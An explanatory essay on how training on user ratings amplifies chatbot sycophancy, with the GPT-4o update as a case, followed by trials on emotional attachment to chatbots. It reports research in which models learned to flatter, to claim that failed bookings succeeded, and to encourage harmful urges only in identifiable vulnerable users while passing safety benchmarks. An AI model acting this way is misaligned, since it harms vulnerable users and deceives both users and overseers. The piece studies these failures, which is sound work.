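If a reward model favours agreement, best-of-N sampling makes a chatbot agree with users more often. Suppose half of the chatbot's drafts agree with the user and the reward model always ranks agreement higher. With four drafts, the user sees disagreement only when all four disagree, which happens $(1/2)^4 = 1/16$ of the time, so the user sees agreement 94% of the time. Even if only one draft in ten agreed, the user would see agreement 34% of the time.

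Reinforcement learning builds the preference into the model itself. In the usual form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, developers train a reward model on their choices, and the language model then changes so that its replies score higher. Developers normally add a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the ideal solution to this problem:

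$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

The left side is the probability that the trained model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The right side multiplies the original model's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward $r$. The number $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a model starts out equally likely to agree with a user's mistake or correct it, and agreement earns 0.2 more reward. With $\beta$ at 10, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{10 \times 0.2}$, or about 7.4, so agreement rises from 50% of replies to 88%.

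A gap of 0.2 is small. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into rewards, it means raters preferred the agreeing reply about 55% of the time. Training has turned this near-even split into a strong tendency to agree. At a strength of 5, agreement would reach 73%, and at 20 it would reach 98%. The result also depends on how often the original model agreed with the mistake. If it did so only 2% of the time, a strength of 10 would raise that to 13%. Shapira and colleagues make the general point that optimisation has very little to amplify when a model is nearly certain of its answer, whatever the user believes.

 

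The same reasoning applies to any trait, such as length, warmth or a closing question. If $g$ measures how far a reply shows the trait, then training changes its average by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(g,\, e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

where the covariance is taken over the original model's replies. It is positive when the trait is more common among replies with a high exponential weight. In the example it comes to 0.38, the rise from 50% to 88%. Nobody has to reward the trait on purpose, because a correlation is enough.

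Developers also can't just check that corrections score higher on average, because training can still favor agreement. Suppose every correction scores 0.1, while 19 in 20 agreeing replies score zero and the twentieth scores 1. Agreement has the lower average, 0.05. Training at a strength of 1 makes agreement slightly less common. At a strength of 10, the rare high-scoring agreeing replies dominate, and agreement makes up more than 99% of replies.

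Optimisation can also reduce sycophancy. If the reward gap in the first example were reversed, agreement would fall to 12%. To test whether real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. As the number of drafts grew, best-of-N sampling made the chosen replies more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. This fits the theory well, and means that optimisation reduced sycophancy on most of these prompts. Companies' private reward models may favour agreement more or less often.

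The authors conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to favour a reply that shares it. They did not test this, but a thumbs-up button collects ratings from the person who wrote the prompt. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of replies that endorse a false belief. In the two-reply example, a penalty of 0.2 would cancel the effect. In practice, the developer would need software that reliably recognises agreement, and training could push the model towards subtle forms of agreement that the software misses.

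### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. It completed the release on Friday and by Sunday had noticed a problem. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions as well as flattering people. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

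OpenAI builds such updates by testing many small changes separately and combining the promising ones. It first trains the model to imitate good answers, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It has not said what the primary signal measured.

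The formula from the previous section shows how this could happen even if the primary signal is sound. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a correction 0.1 above agreement, thumbs data scores agreement 0.5 above a correction, and the two replies start out equally likely. At a strength of 10, training on the primary signal alone would reduce agreement to 27%. If thumbs data supplies a tenth of the total reward, agreement settles at 40%, and if it supplies a fifth, at 55%. A change that looks harmless by itself can therefore make agreement the more likely reply when combined with other changes.

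The thumbs ratings are a plausible but unproven cause of the flattery. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and it has not published a comparison with a model trained without the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Some of the problem may be older than the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

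OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Early ratings can mislead in other products too. In an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, people at first gave good ratings to conversations that undermined their decision-making, according to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*.

The launch decision is better documented than the cause. OpenAI's automated tests of the model generally looked good, though none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the update. Some of the expert testers who try each model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the figures over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

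The *New York Times* found that return visits also counted in the update's favour. According to The Decoder, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that the winning version, called "HH" internally, was too sycophantic, but management approved it anyway. OpenAI says its A/B tests measure usage patterns, among other things, but attributes the launch more generally to users' positive reactions.

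User ratings affected training, and return visits then helped OpenAI decide which finished version to release. This second step resembles Chai's best-of-N sampling, but it selects among whole models instead of draft replies. The selection is much weaker because OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, whereas Chai's system made a choice at every message. But each of OpenAI's choices reached hundreds of millions of people.

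This is some of the most direct public evidence that a company's interest in return visits can change how a general assistant behaves. OpenAI measured approval and return visits but had no measure of flattery in its release tests, and it gave the results it had more weight than the concerns of people who had noticed the flattery. The evidence does not show that anyone at OpenAI wanted a flattering model.

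### What models learn from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when developers train on ratings for longer and with fewer safeguards than OpenAI did. They let Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, talk to users played by other language models, and trained it on the resulting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They repeated this cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

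The researchers built four settings. In the first, users told a chatbot therapist about an urge, such as to take drugs or steal, and rewarded the chatbot for supporting it. The chatbot learned to encourage them. In the second, the chatbot tried to book something, such as a flight, but its booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and could not see the tool, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. In the third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. In the fourth, users discussed politics, and the chatbot learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Similar training also made Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, behave worse.

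At first, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only some users rewarded encouragement and the rest preferred sound advice. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to identify them from what they had revealed about themselves. It encouraged their harmful urges while still advising everyone else properly.

An invented example shows why training would favour a model that encourages harmful urges only in vulnerable users. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable. Good advice gets a thumbs-up from 90% of ordinary users and 20% of vulnerable ones, while encouraging a harmful urge gets one from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of vulnerable ones. Giving everyone good advice produces an approval rate of 88.6%, and encouraging everyone produces 11.6%. A model that treats the groups differently gets 90%. A company watching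 the average would see a slightly better product, with approval up 1.4 points.

A model has less opportunity for this kind of targeting when paid raters judge its answers, because it usually knows nothing about them. It can learn a lot about a user from her messages and any stored memory of her.

The researchers' attempts to fix the problem partly backfired. They mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, which improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and began to talk users out of making one, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Public tests for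 sycophancy and toxic language often did not distinguish the trained models from the originals, and they did not detect the version that targeted 2% of users.

The simulation shows what training can produce if some users reward harmful replies and can be identified, but not how many real people do so. The researchers chose the 2% figure for the experiment, and it is not an estimate of how many chatbot users are vulnerable. Language models supplied the ratings, and the researchers picked scenarios where they expected problems. In the smoking scenario, the simulated users had a good experience after taking the harmful step and then rated the chatbot more highly, which the authors admit is unrealistic. Conversations lasted one or two exchanges, so the study did not test slower forms of manipulation. The researchers tried training over longer conversations, but it was unstable.

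### Sources of sycophancy other than user ratings

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) challenge the assumption that people's ratings strongly favour flattery. They distinguish deserved agreement from what they call inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim. They then look for pressure towards agreement in human ratings, automated grading and the personal information that assistants receive about users.

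For human ratings, they used a language model to score how agreeable the replies were in three public datasets. They then took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply and subtracted the share in which people preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on competing answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on raters in five countries. In many comparisons, the two replies were equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

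These gaps are weak evidence that people prefer flattery, but weak preferences can still matter. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. In the worked example above, a 55% preference was enough to produce agreement in 88% of replies. That comparison is limited because agreeable replies may win for other reasons and most of the agreement may be deserved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test the effect of training a model on the ratings.

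There are large exceptions to the average. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters leaned against it by 2.3. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, so the result fits Shapira's conjecture about people who rate replies to themselves, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it. People bring moral and interpersonal claims to a chatbot after a quarrel, so a low average offers little reassurance about the replies they will get.

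In the second part of the study, the researchers replaced human raters with a language model that scored replies against a written rubric. They searched for 20 appealing values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, and had another model write the rubrics without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training on rubrics that stressed these values, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% with rubrics that stressed the opposite.

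The study's increase of about three points shows that an AI judge can teach sycophancy without any user reactions. The effect is modest. Stressing the chosen values raised the sycophancy rate only two points above the 37.9% from a neutral rubric, and values picked at random moved the rate in both directions. However, the increase was still growing, from 0.3 points after ten training steps to almost three after a thousand.

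User profiles had a larger effect. Across 14 models, putting a one-paragraph description of the user just before her question raised inappropriate agreement by seven points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference, and the effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. The models were not retrained between the two conditions, so a memory feature can make a model more sycophantic just by supplying a description of the user. The profiles and questions were synthetic, and the researchers present the result as a stress test rather than an estimate of the effect in ordinary use.

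The three sources can't be ranked by these numbers, because the first set describes which replies people preferred and the other two describe how a model behaved. Meta also has an interest in the outcome. It runs consumer AI products and can collect user reactions on an enormous scale, so a finding that human preferences are fairly harmless suits it. The finding about profiles doesn't suit it, since Meta sells a personal agent that works through users' own accounts. The company has released the study's code, which makes it easier for others to check both findings.

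Other research finds some of the behaviour earlier in training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, ranging from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to finished assistants. They gave each one multiple-choice questions along with a wrong suggestion. Every base model shifted towards the suggestion, more so when it came from a professor than from a stranger known to be unreliable. Models can evidently learn this deference from ordinary text.

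Models' tendency to give way in conversation had a different origin. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept a correct answer, but every later version gave up correct answers more often than its base model. The change was already present after supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers, before it trains on anyone's preferences. Preference training then reduced this tendency in the Tülu-3 family of models but increased it further in the OLMo-2 family.

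Yao and colleagues tested mostly small models, looked only at the answer letter each model chose, and stopped after two turns. Within those limits, their results show that user ratings are not the only source of sycophancy. The results are compatible with the theory of amplification, which holds that a model must already show some agreement with users before preference training can increase or decrease it.

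### How sycophantic current models are

Estimates for current models vary widely because researchers count different things. The Meta study used questions written to tempt models into agreement, and its 14 models agreed inappropriately between 0.18% and 47.88% of the time before they were given any profile. The average was 34% when the user sounded closed to disagreement and 14% when the user sounded open to it, so models may be least likely to correct the people who most need it.

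In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) measured whether models offered more arguments for or against the way a user was already leaning. They sent 60 standard opening messages about decisions such as investing and sharing money to 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots in September 2026. Every model gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones on average. This slant showed no upward trend after 2024, which counts against the idea that competition is steadily making models more flattering. Some supporting arguments are good ones, so the slant is not necessarily an error.

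Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether people want more flattery. In an experiment with 1,500 participants, one group talked to a chatbot with ordinary instructions and another to a chatbot told to be more sycophantic. The second group rated their chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though that difference could easily be chance.

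This seems to conflict with the GPT-4o update's win in its A/B test. One explanation, which the paper suggests, is that people like some sycophancy and current models already supply about as much as they want. The study's more sycophantic chatbot was much more sycophantic than any of the 102 models on the market. The settings also differ. The study's participants were solving set problems and judged the chatbot straight after each conversation, whereas OpenAI was watching people bring their own concerns to ChatGPT and decide whether to return.

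Only a company can easily measure sycophancy in its users' real conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew on a sample of one million chats from March and April 2026. In about 38,000 of them, users asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of these chats overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationship chats had the most cases, about 1,100. In a typical case, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side.

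The rate was 18% in conversations where the user challenged Claude and 9% where they did not. Yao's team saw a similar pattern in small open models. People challenged Claude most often over relationships, in 21% of those conversations, though a person who objects to relationship advice may also be adding facts that justify a change of mind.

All these figures depend on grading by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's staff checked only a small number of the model's judgements by hand, and the company has an interest in low figures. But it also published the two high ones, and none of the other studies described here gives a comparable breakdown.

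Anthropic used the results to train its next models. It wrote artificial conversations about relationships, using the kinds of pushback that had worked on Claude. The model answered each one twice, and another copy of Claude graded the answers against the company's written principles. Replacing user approval with an AI judge can avoid the bias of a thumbs-up button, but the grades then depend on how the principles are worded, as Meta's rubrics showed.

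Anthropic tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which an earlier Claude had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it also improved on other subjects. These conversations were deliberately difficult, so the 25% rate in ordinary relationship chats has not necessarily halved. Anthropic also changed many other things between the two models, and it says it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

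## How emotional attachment to chatbots develops over weeks

Most of the evidence on chatbots that flatter users or try to keep them from leaving comes from short conversations, but attachment takes longer to form. By June the bookkeeper talks to her chatbot most evenings, and she may feel differently about it than she did in March. Since 2024, several research groups have followed chatbot users for three to five weeks, long enough to see whether they enjoy the conversations more or less over time, or just find them harder to give up.

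### Wanting and liking

Research on reward distinguishes liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, so someone who enjoys conversations seeks more of them and stops if they become dull. In some addictions, wanting continues after liking fades, as when a gambler feels driven back to a machine that stopped being fun years ago. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to chatbots and treats rising wanting combined with falling liking as a signal that dependence is forming.

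Boredom normally limits a habit, but it probably won't end one if the wish to return no longer depends on enjoyment. Suppose a bookkeeper talks to a chatbot in the evenings. In March she rates her enjoyment of the conversations at 80 out of 100 and how much she would miss them at 20. In June the figures are 65 and 45, so she enjoys the conversations less but would miss them more.

A gap between wanting to use a chatbot and enjoying it does not prove dependence. Someone may want to use her accounting software every morning without enjoying it, because it is useful. In long friendships, too, the early excitement fades while attachment deepens, and the friends still help each other. Researchers therefore also need to know whether people are better off for continuing to use the chatbot.

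### One model at five levels of warmth

Kirk and her co-authors, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, wanted to vary how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship and leave the rest of its behaviour alone. They used a steering vector. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text as a long list of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the first while the model is running:

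$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the model's own list of numbers at one layer, $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is the dose. To find $v$, the researchers had language models write about 16,000 pairs of replies, one friendly and personal, the other detached. They then searched for the $v$ that made the friendly replies more likely when added to $h$ and the detached ones more likely when subtracted.

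The researchers applied the vector to the openly available model Llama-3.1-70B. A strength of zero leaves the model unchanged. At +1, its replies include jokes, simulated emotions, claims of experiences it never had and expressions of personal interest in the user. At −1, they are cold and formal. Written instructions could have produced similar personalities, but users can override instructions during a conversation. When simulated users asked for a change of style halfway through a conversation, the behaviour of instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while that of strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

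In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up and 1,996 had at least one conversation. They talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), either personal topics or debates about UK policy, and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session, and 87% of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

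The table compares the warmer versions (doses above zero) with the colder ones (doses below zero), on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Warmer versions minus colder versions | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is engaging | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| The AI is helpful | +0.2, no detectable difference | No detectable change in the gap |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster at higher doses |
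| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster at higher doses |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for answers at the start |

Kirk and colleagues conclude that how much people wanted the chatbots stopped tracking how much they liked them. The warmer versions lost much of their appeal, yet people became sadder about parting from them and more inclined to seek AI companionship later. A single session had no detectable effect on that inclination a month afterwards, so repetition seems to matter.

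Ratings of the warmer versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the colder versions rose by 0.19. From the first session to the twentieth, that adds up to a loss of 3.2 points and a gain of 3.6. Slightly more than half of the narrowing in the gap therefore came from people getting used to the colder versions, so it is easy to overstate how much liking for the warmer ones fell.

The measure of wanting also has a weakness, because most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. The statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" means something different when no more conversations will follow. All the groups faced the same ending, so it cannot explain why the warmer versions produced more sadness overall than the others. However, the evidence that this difference grew over time is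 statistically marginal.

The researchers also let participants spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Leaving without a word was quicker, unlike in the companion apps that plead with users to stay. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies. On average, people said goodbye to the warmer versions no more often than to the colder ones, because they also said goodbye surprisingly often to the coldest version. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

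Averages can hide different reactions, so the team also sorted participants by their individual trends. Liking and wanting rose together in 45% of people and fell together in 18%. Another 14% liked the AI more without wanting it more. In the remaining 23%, wanting rose as liking fell, the pattern the researchers associate with dependence. They estimate that one more person would fall into this group for every 23 given a warmer version instead of a colder one, an increase of about four percentage points. Combining warmth with personal topics would add one for every 11 people.

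These figures describe the direction of a trend, so they could include someone whose sadness rose from very low to fairly low. They do not mean that 23% of participants became dependent.

Using warmer chatbots for four weeks had no detectable benefit for psychosocial health, which the study measured with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of at most 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. Warmer versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month.

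People who discussed personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy. A comparison with the single-session group suggests that the policy debates helped and the personal conversations had no effect, though again the researchers had not randomised that comparison. If the bookkeeper spends an evening discussing her quarrel with her sister, it may do her no harm but take time she could have used better.

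Participants clearly noticed whether the model remembered them, and memory made the AI seem a little more like a friend. But it had no detectable effect on most outcomes, despite its importance to companies. A stored history can make a product inconvenient to leave without making users fonder of it.

### Moderate warmth appealed most

Engagement, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and wanting companionship in future all peaked at a warmth dose of about 0.5. At the full dose of 1, people liked the model less and became less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel about robots that look almost human.

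To place ordinary products on this scale, the team had GPT-4.1 score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for how strongly they sought a relationship. GPT-4.1 also scored the steered versions of Llama on the same prompts. The median 2025 model matched a dose of 0.28 (margin of error 0.22 to 0.39), a little more than halfway from the unsteered Llama to the most appealing dose. Scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

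No participant used a model at 0.28, so its effects must be estimated from a curve fitted to the five tested doses. The automated scores also cover only replies to prompts the researchers chose, many of which invited personal replies. Still, typical assistants in 2025 were closer to the dose that produced the most attachment than to the cold end of the scale, and most were not sold as companions.

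A company that trains its models on user ratings will see an 11-point advantage for warmth if it collects them after the first conversation, and a four-point advantage if it waits until the twentieth. Waiting gives a more accurate picture of what people enjoy, but the company would still choose the warmer model. To find that the warmth added nothing, it would have to measure something other than enjoyment, such as helpfulness or health.

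### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The other large trial came from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 981 people who used ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to free choice of topic, a daily personal prompt (such as what the participant was most grateful for) or a daily impersonal prompt. This made nine conditions of about 109 people each.

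A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), adds that the team had recruited 2,539 people, so only 39% finished. Kirk's trial kept 91% of those who started talking. Losing 61% of recruits can distort the results if, for example, people who found the chatbot unpleasant dropped out of some conditions more than others.

The randomised comparisons give the clearest results on time spent, and they show that design choices can raise engagement. People assigned the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. The time it takes to speak and listen may explain some of the difference between voice and text, but not the difference between the two voices. People also had longer conversations when they chose the topic themselves than when they were given either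 kind of prompt.

The results for well-being are harder to interpret. After adjusting for time spent, the researchers found less emotional dependence with either voice than with text, and slightly less with the engaging voice than with the neutral one. Participants assigned personal topics were a little lonelier than those who chose their own, but also less dependent. These effects were small, and the largest coefficient for dependence among the voices and topics was 0.11 on a five-point scale.

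Adjusting for time also weakens the comparison, because the voice affected how long people talked. The experiment controlled which version people received but not how long they used it. The adjusted results compare people who spent equal time with different versions, and someone who types for six minutes may be a keener user than someone who speaks for six.

Fang's trial seems to contradict Kirk's finding that warmth increases attachment, but this may be partly because the text condition had the warmest wording. Automated classifiers found empathy in 47% of ChatGPT's text messages, 43% of those in the engaging voice and 29% of those in the neutral voice. That fits the higher dependence with text, but not the small advantage of the engaging voice over the neutral one. The findings on conversation topics are easier to reconcile, because Kirk's team compared personal conversations with assigned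 policy debates, whereas Fang's team compared them with conversations on topics people chose themselves, which could include the things they cared about most.

The trial's widely reported finding is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less sociable, with more problematic use, even after adjusting for their starting levels. Phang and colleagues found that the changes in dependence and socialising were clearest among the heaviest users.

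This does not show that heavy use caused the harm, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might turn to ChatGPT for half an hour a day and also finish the month lonelier. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not account for this, because the break-up came later. Dependence and problematic use were also first measured at the end of week one, so those measurements already included any effects of the first week's use. A trial that assigned some people to five minutes a day and others to thirty could test whether longer use causes the harm.

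The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did socialising with other people, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Phang and colleagues also used software to look for emotional language in more than three million conversations from ordinary ChatGPT accounts, so that no one had to read them. Even among about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode, most rarely or never showed signs such as affection or seeking support, but a small group showed them in more than half of their conversations. For most, emotional language stayed level or declined over time, but for a minority it increased. Averages can therefore hide the heavy users who were developing an emotional relationship with the chatbot, because the typical heavy user was not.

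OpenAI helped design and write up both studies of its own product. It has an interest in reassuring results, but it published the unwelcome finding about heavy users, and outside researchers could not have analysed the accounts without its help.

### Trials that found little or no dependence

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes a smaller trial that did include a group without a chatbot. The researchers assigned 183 people to either talk to Replika or play *New York Times* word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, they found no overall difference in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not at the end of the third.

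Four weeks later, 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey (22%) said they had continued after the study, compared with 40 of the 65 game players (62%). Only six people said they were still using Replika. This is good evidence that most people who try a companion chatbot at a researcher's request do not keep using it, but weaker evidence about people who go looking for a companion. The comparison is also demanding, since puzzle publishers design daily games to bring people back.

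The trial was too small to reveal much about rare reactions. Suh and colleagues found with their scale that about 6% of people developed a problem. At that rate, a group of 78 Replika users would include about five such people, too few to change the average much. Guingrich and Graziano found that participants who were lonelier or had more mental-health problems did not report a greater effect on their relationships. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike did report larger effects, which they mostly described as positive.

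In a five-week experiment that Chandra and colleagues ran in 2024, 89 people used an assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini for at least ten minutes a day to talk about their feelings and relationships, while 60 others used AI as they normally would. The first group became more attached to the AI, but neither group reported more dependence on it. A year later, Suh and colleagues studied participants from both groups and found no reliable difference in dependence, problematic use or social connectedness. The people assigned to emotional conversations were somewhat lonelier, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

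Participants in Kirk's study may have become attached to the chatbot without becoming dependent on it. Her team measured sadness at parting and an intention to seek more companionship, which are signs of attachment and wanting, but did not show that anyone had tried to stop and failed. Together, the trials suggest that a few weeks of assigned conversation can make people fonder of a chatbot, but they do not show that it makes many of them unable to stop using it.

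### How people drift into confiding

Outside experiments, people rarely start using an assistant to find an emotional relationship. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 adults in the United States who used general chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Eight of them also kept a diary for four weeks. Most had started with work, study or planning, then moved on to relationship advice and later to venting, often without noticing. One realised this only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?"

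Suh's follow-up found a similar pattern. People who had used AI for practical reasons, such as learning or finding information, were somewhat more likely to report problematic use a year later, and emotional use accounted for almost all of that link. The bookkeeper's shift from discussing spreadsheet formulas to discussing her sister therefore seems common, although the study measured emotional and problematic use at the same time and cannot show which came first.

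Many of the people Vecchione interviewed had few alternatives. They described losing their insurance, waiting months for a therapist or being unable to pay $200 for a session. Others did not want to tire their friends with complaints. Vecchione and colleagues argue that apparent overreliance may reflect a lack of other support, which is a fair objection to treating every attached user as a victim of the product's design. A chatbot compares badly with a good therapist, but some of these people realistically had no one else to turn to.

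The same circumstances can make attachment harder to undo. If the chatbot becomes unavailable, someone who confides only in it has no one left to confide in, unlike someone who also confides in other people. This is true whether or not the product did anything to drive other people away.

### The dispute over addiction

Researchers disagree about whether to call any of this addiction. In *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 original studies of robots and chatbots from 2010 to 2025 and concluded that the evidence demonstrates neither true psychological attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction (described in Dolan, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, December 2026).

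Their argument depends on strict definitions. In attachment theory, a person bonded to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, draws confidence from them to explore, and suffers when they are apart. Kirk's sadness score measures one of these four. Behavioural addiction requires that a person lose control of their use, let it crowd out other parts of life, or continue despite real harm. Going to a chatbot for reassurance after a bad day meets none of these conditions for addiction.

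The review covers only a dozen studies, two of them not yet peer reviewed, and its authors do not claim it is exhaustive. They had lost the records of their original search and had to check each included source again. Their conclusion is about what researchers have shown, so some users may still meet the strict definitions.

UBC Engineering's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* describes a study in which University of British Columbia researchers compared 334 Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted, or feared they were, with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse. The posts described being unable to stop thinking about a chatbot, distress on trying to quit, and damage to work and studies. Some users were attached to a companion, while others were absorbed in role-play or in endless rounds of questions and answers. Because these people already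 suspected they were addicted, their posts can show that such experiences exist, but not how common they are or whether a clinician would agree that the users were addicted.

Part of the dispute is over terminology. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on "problematic AI use", note that studies have multiplied without a common framework. Two teams can therefore give the same user different labels. Researchers can still ask whether someone finds it hard to do without a chatbot before they agree on a diagnosis. Calling ordinary fondness an addiction would make the people who need help harder to find.

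### When GPT-4o disappeared

When companies change a product, they sometimes run a rough, unintended test of users' attachment to it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users protested. Some said they had lost a friend or a partner. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. It acknowledged that some people preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style, but permanently retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

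By then, OpenAI said, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users around that time, so the figure could represent several hundred thousand people. It is an imperfect count of users who were attached to the model, because free users could no longer select it and some of those who did may simply have liked how it wrote. The protests in August are also weak evidence about the great majority of users, who moved to a newer model without complaint.

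Users of other products have reacted in similar ways. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study in which some people grieved after an update changed their companion's personality. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which some users described grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping after the companion app Soulmate shut down. In OpenAI's survey of ChatGPT users, heavy users of voice mode reported only slightly more distress at model changes than other users did.

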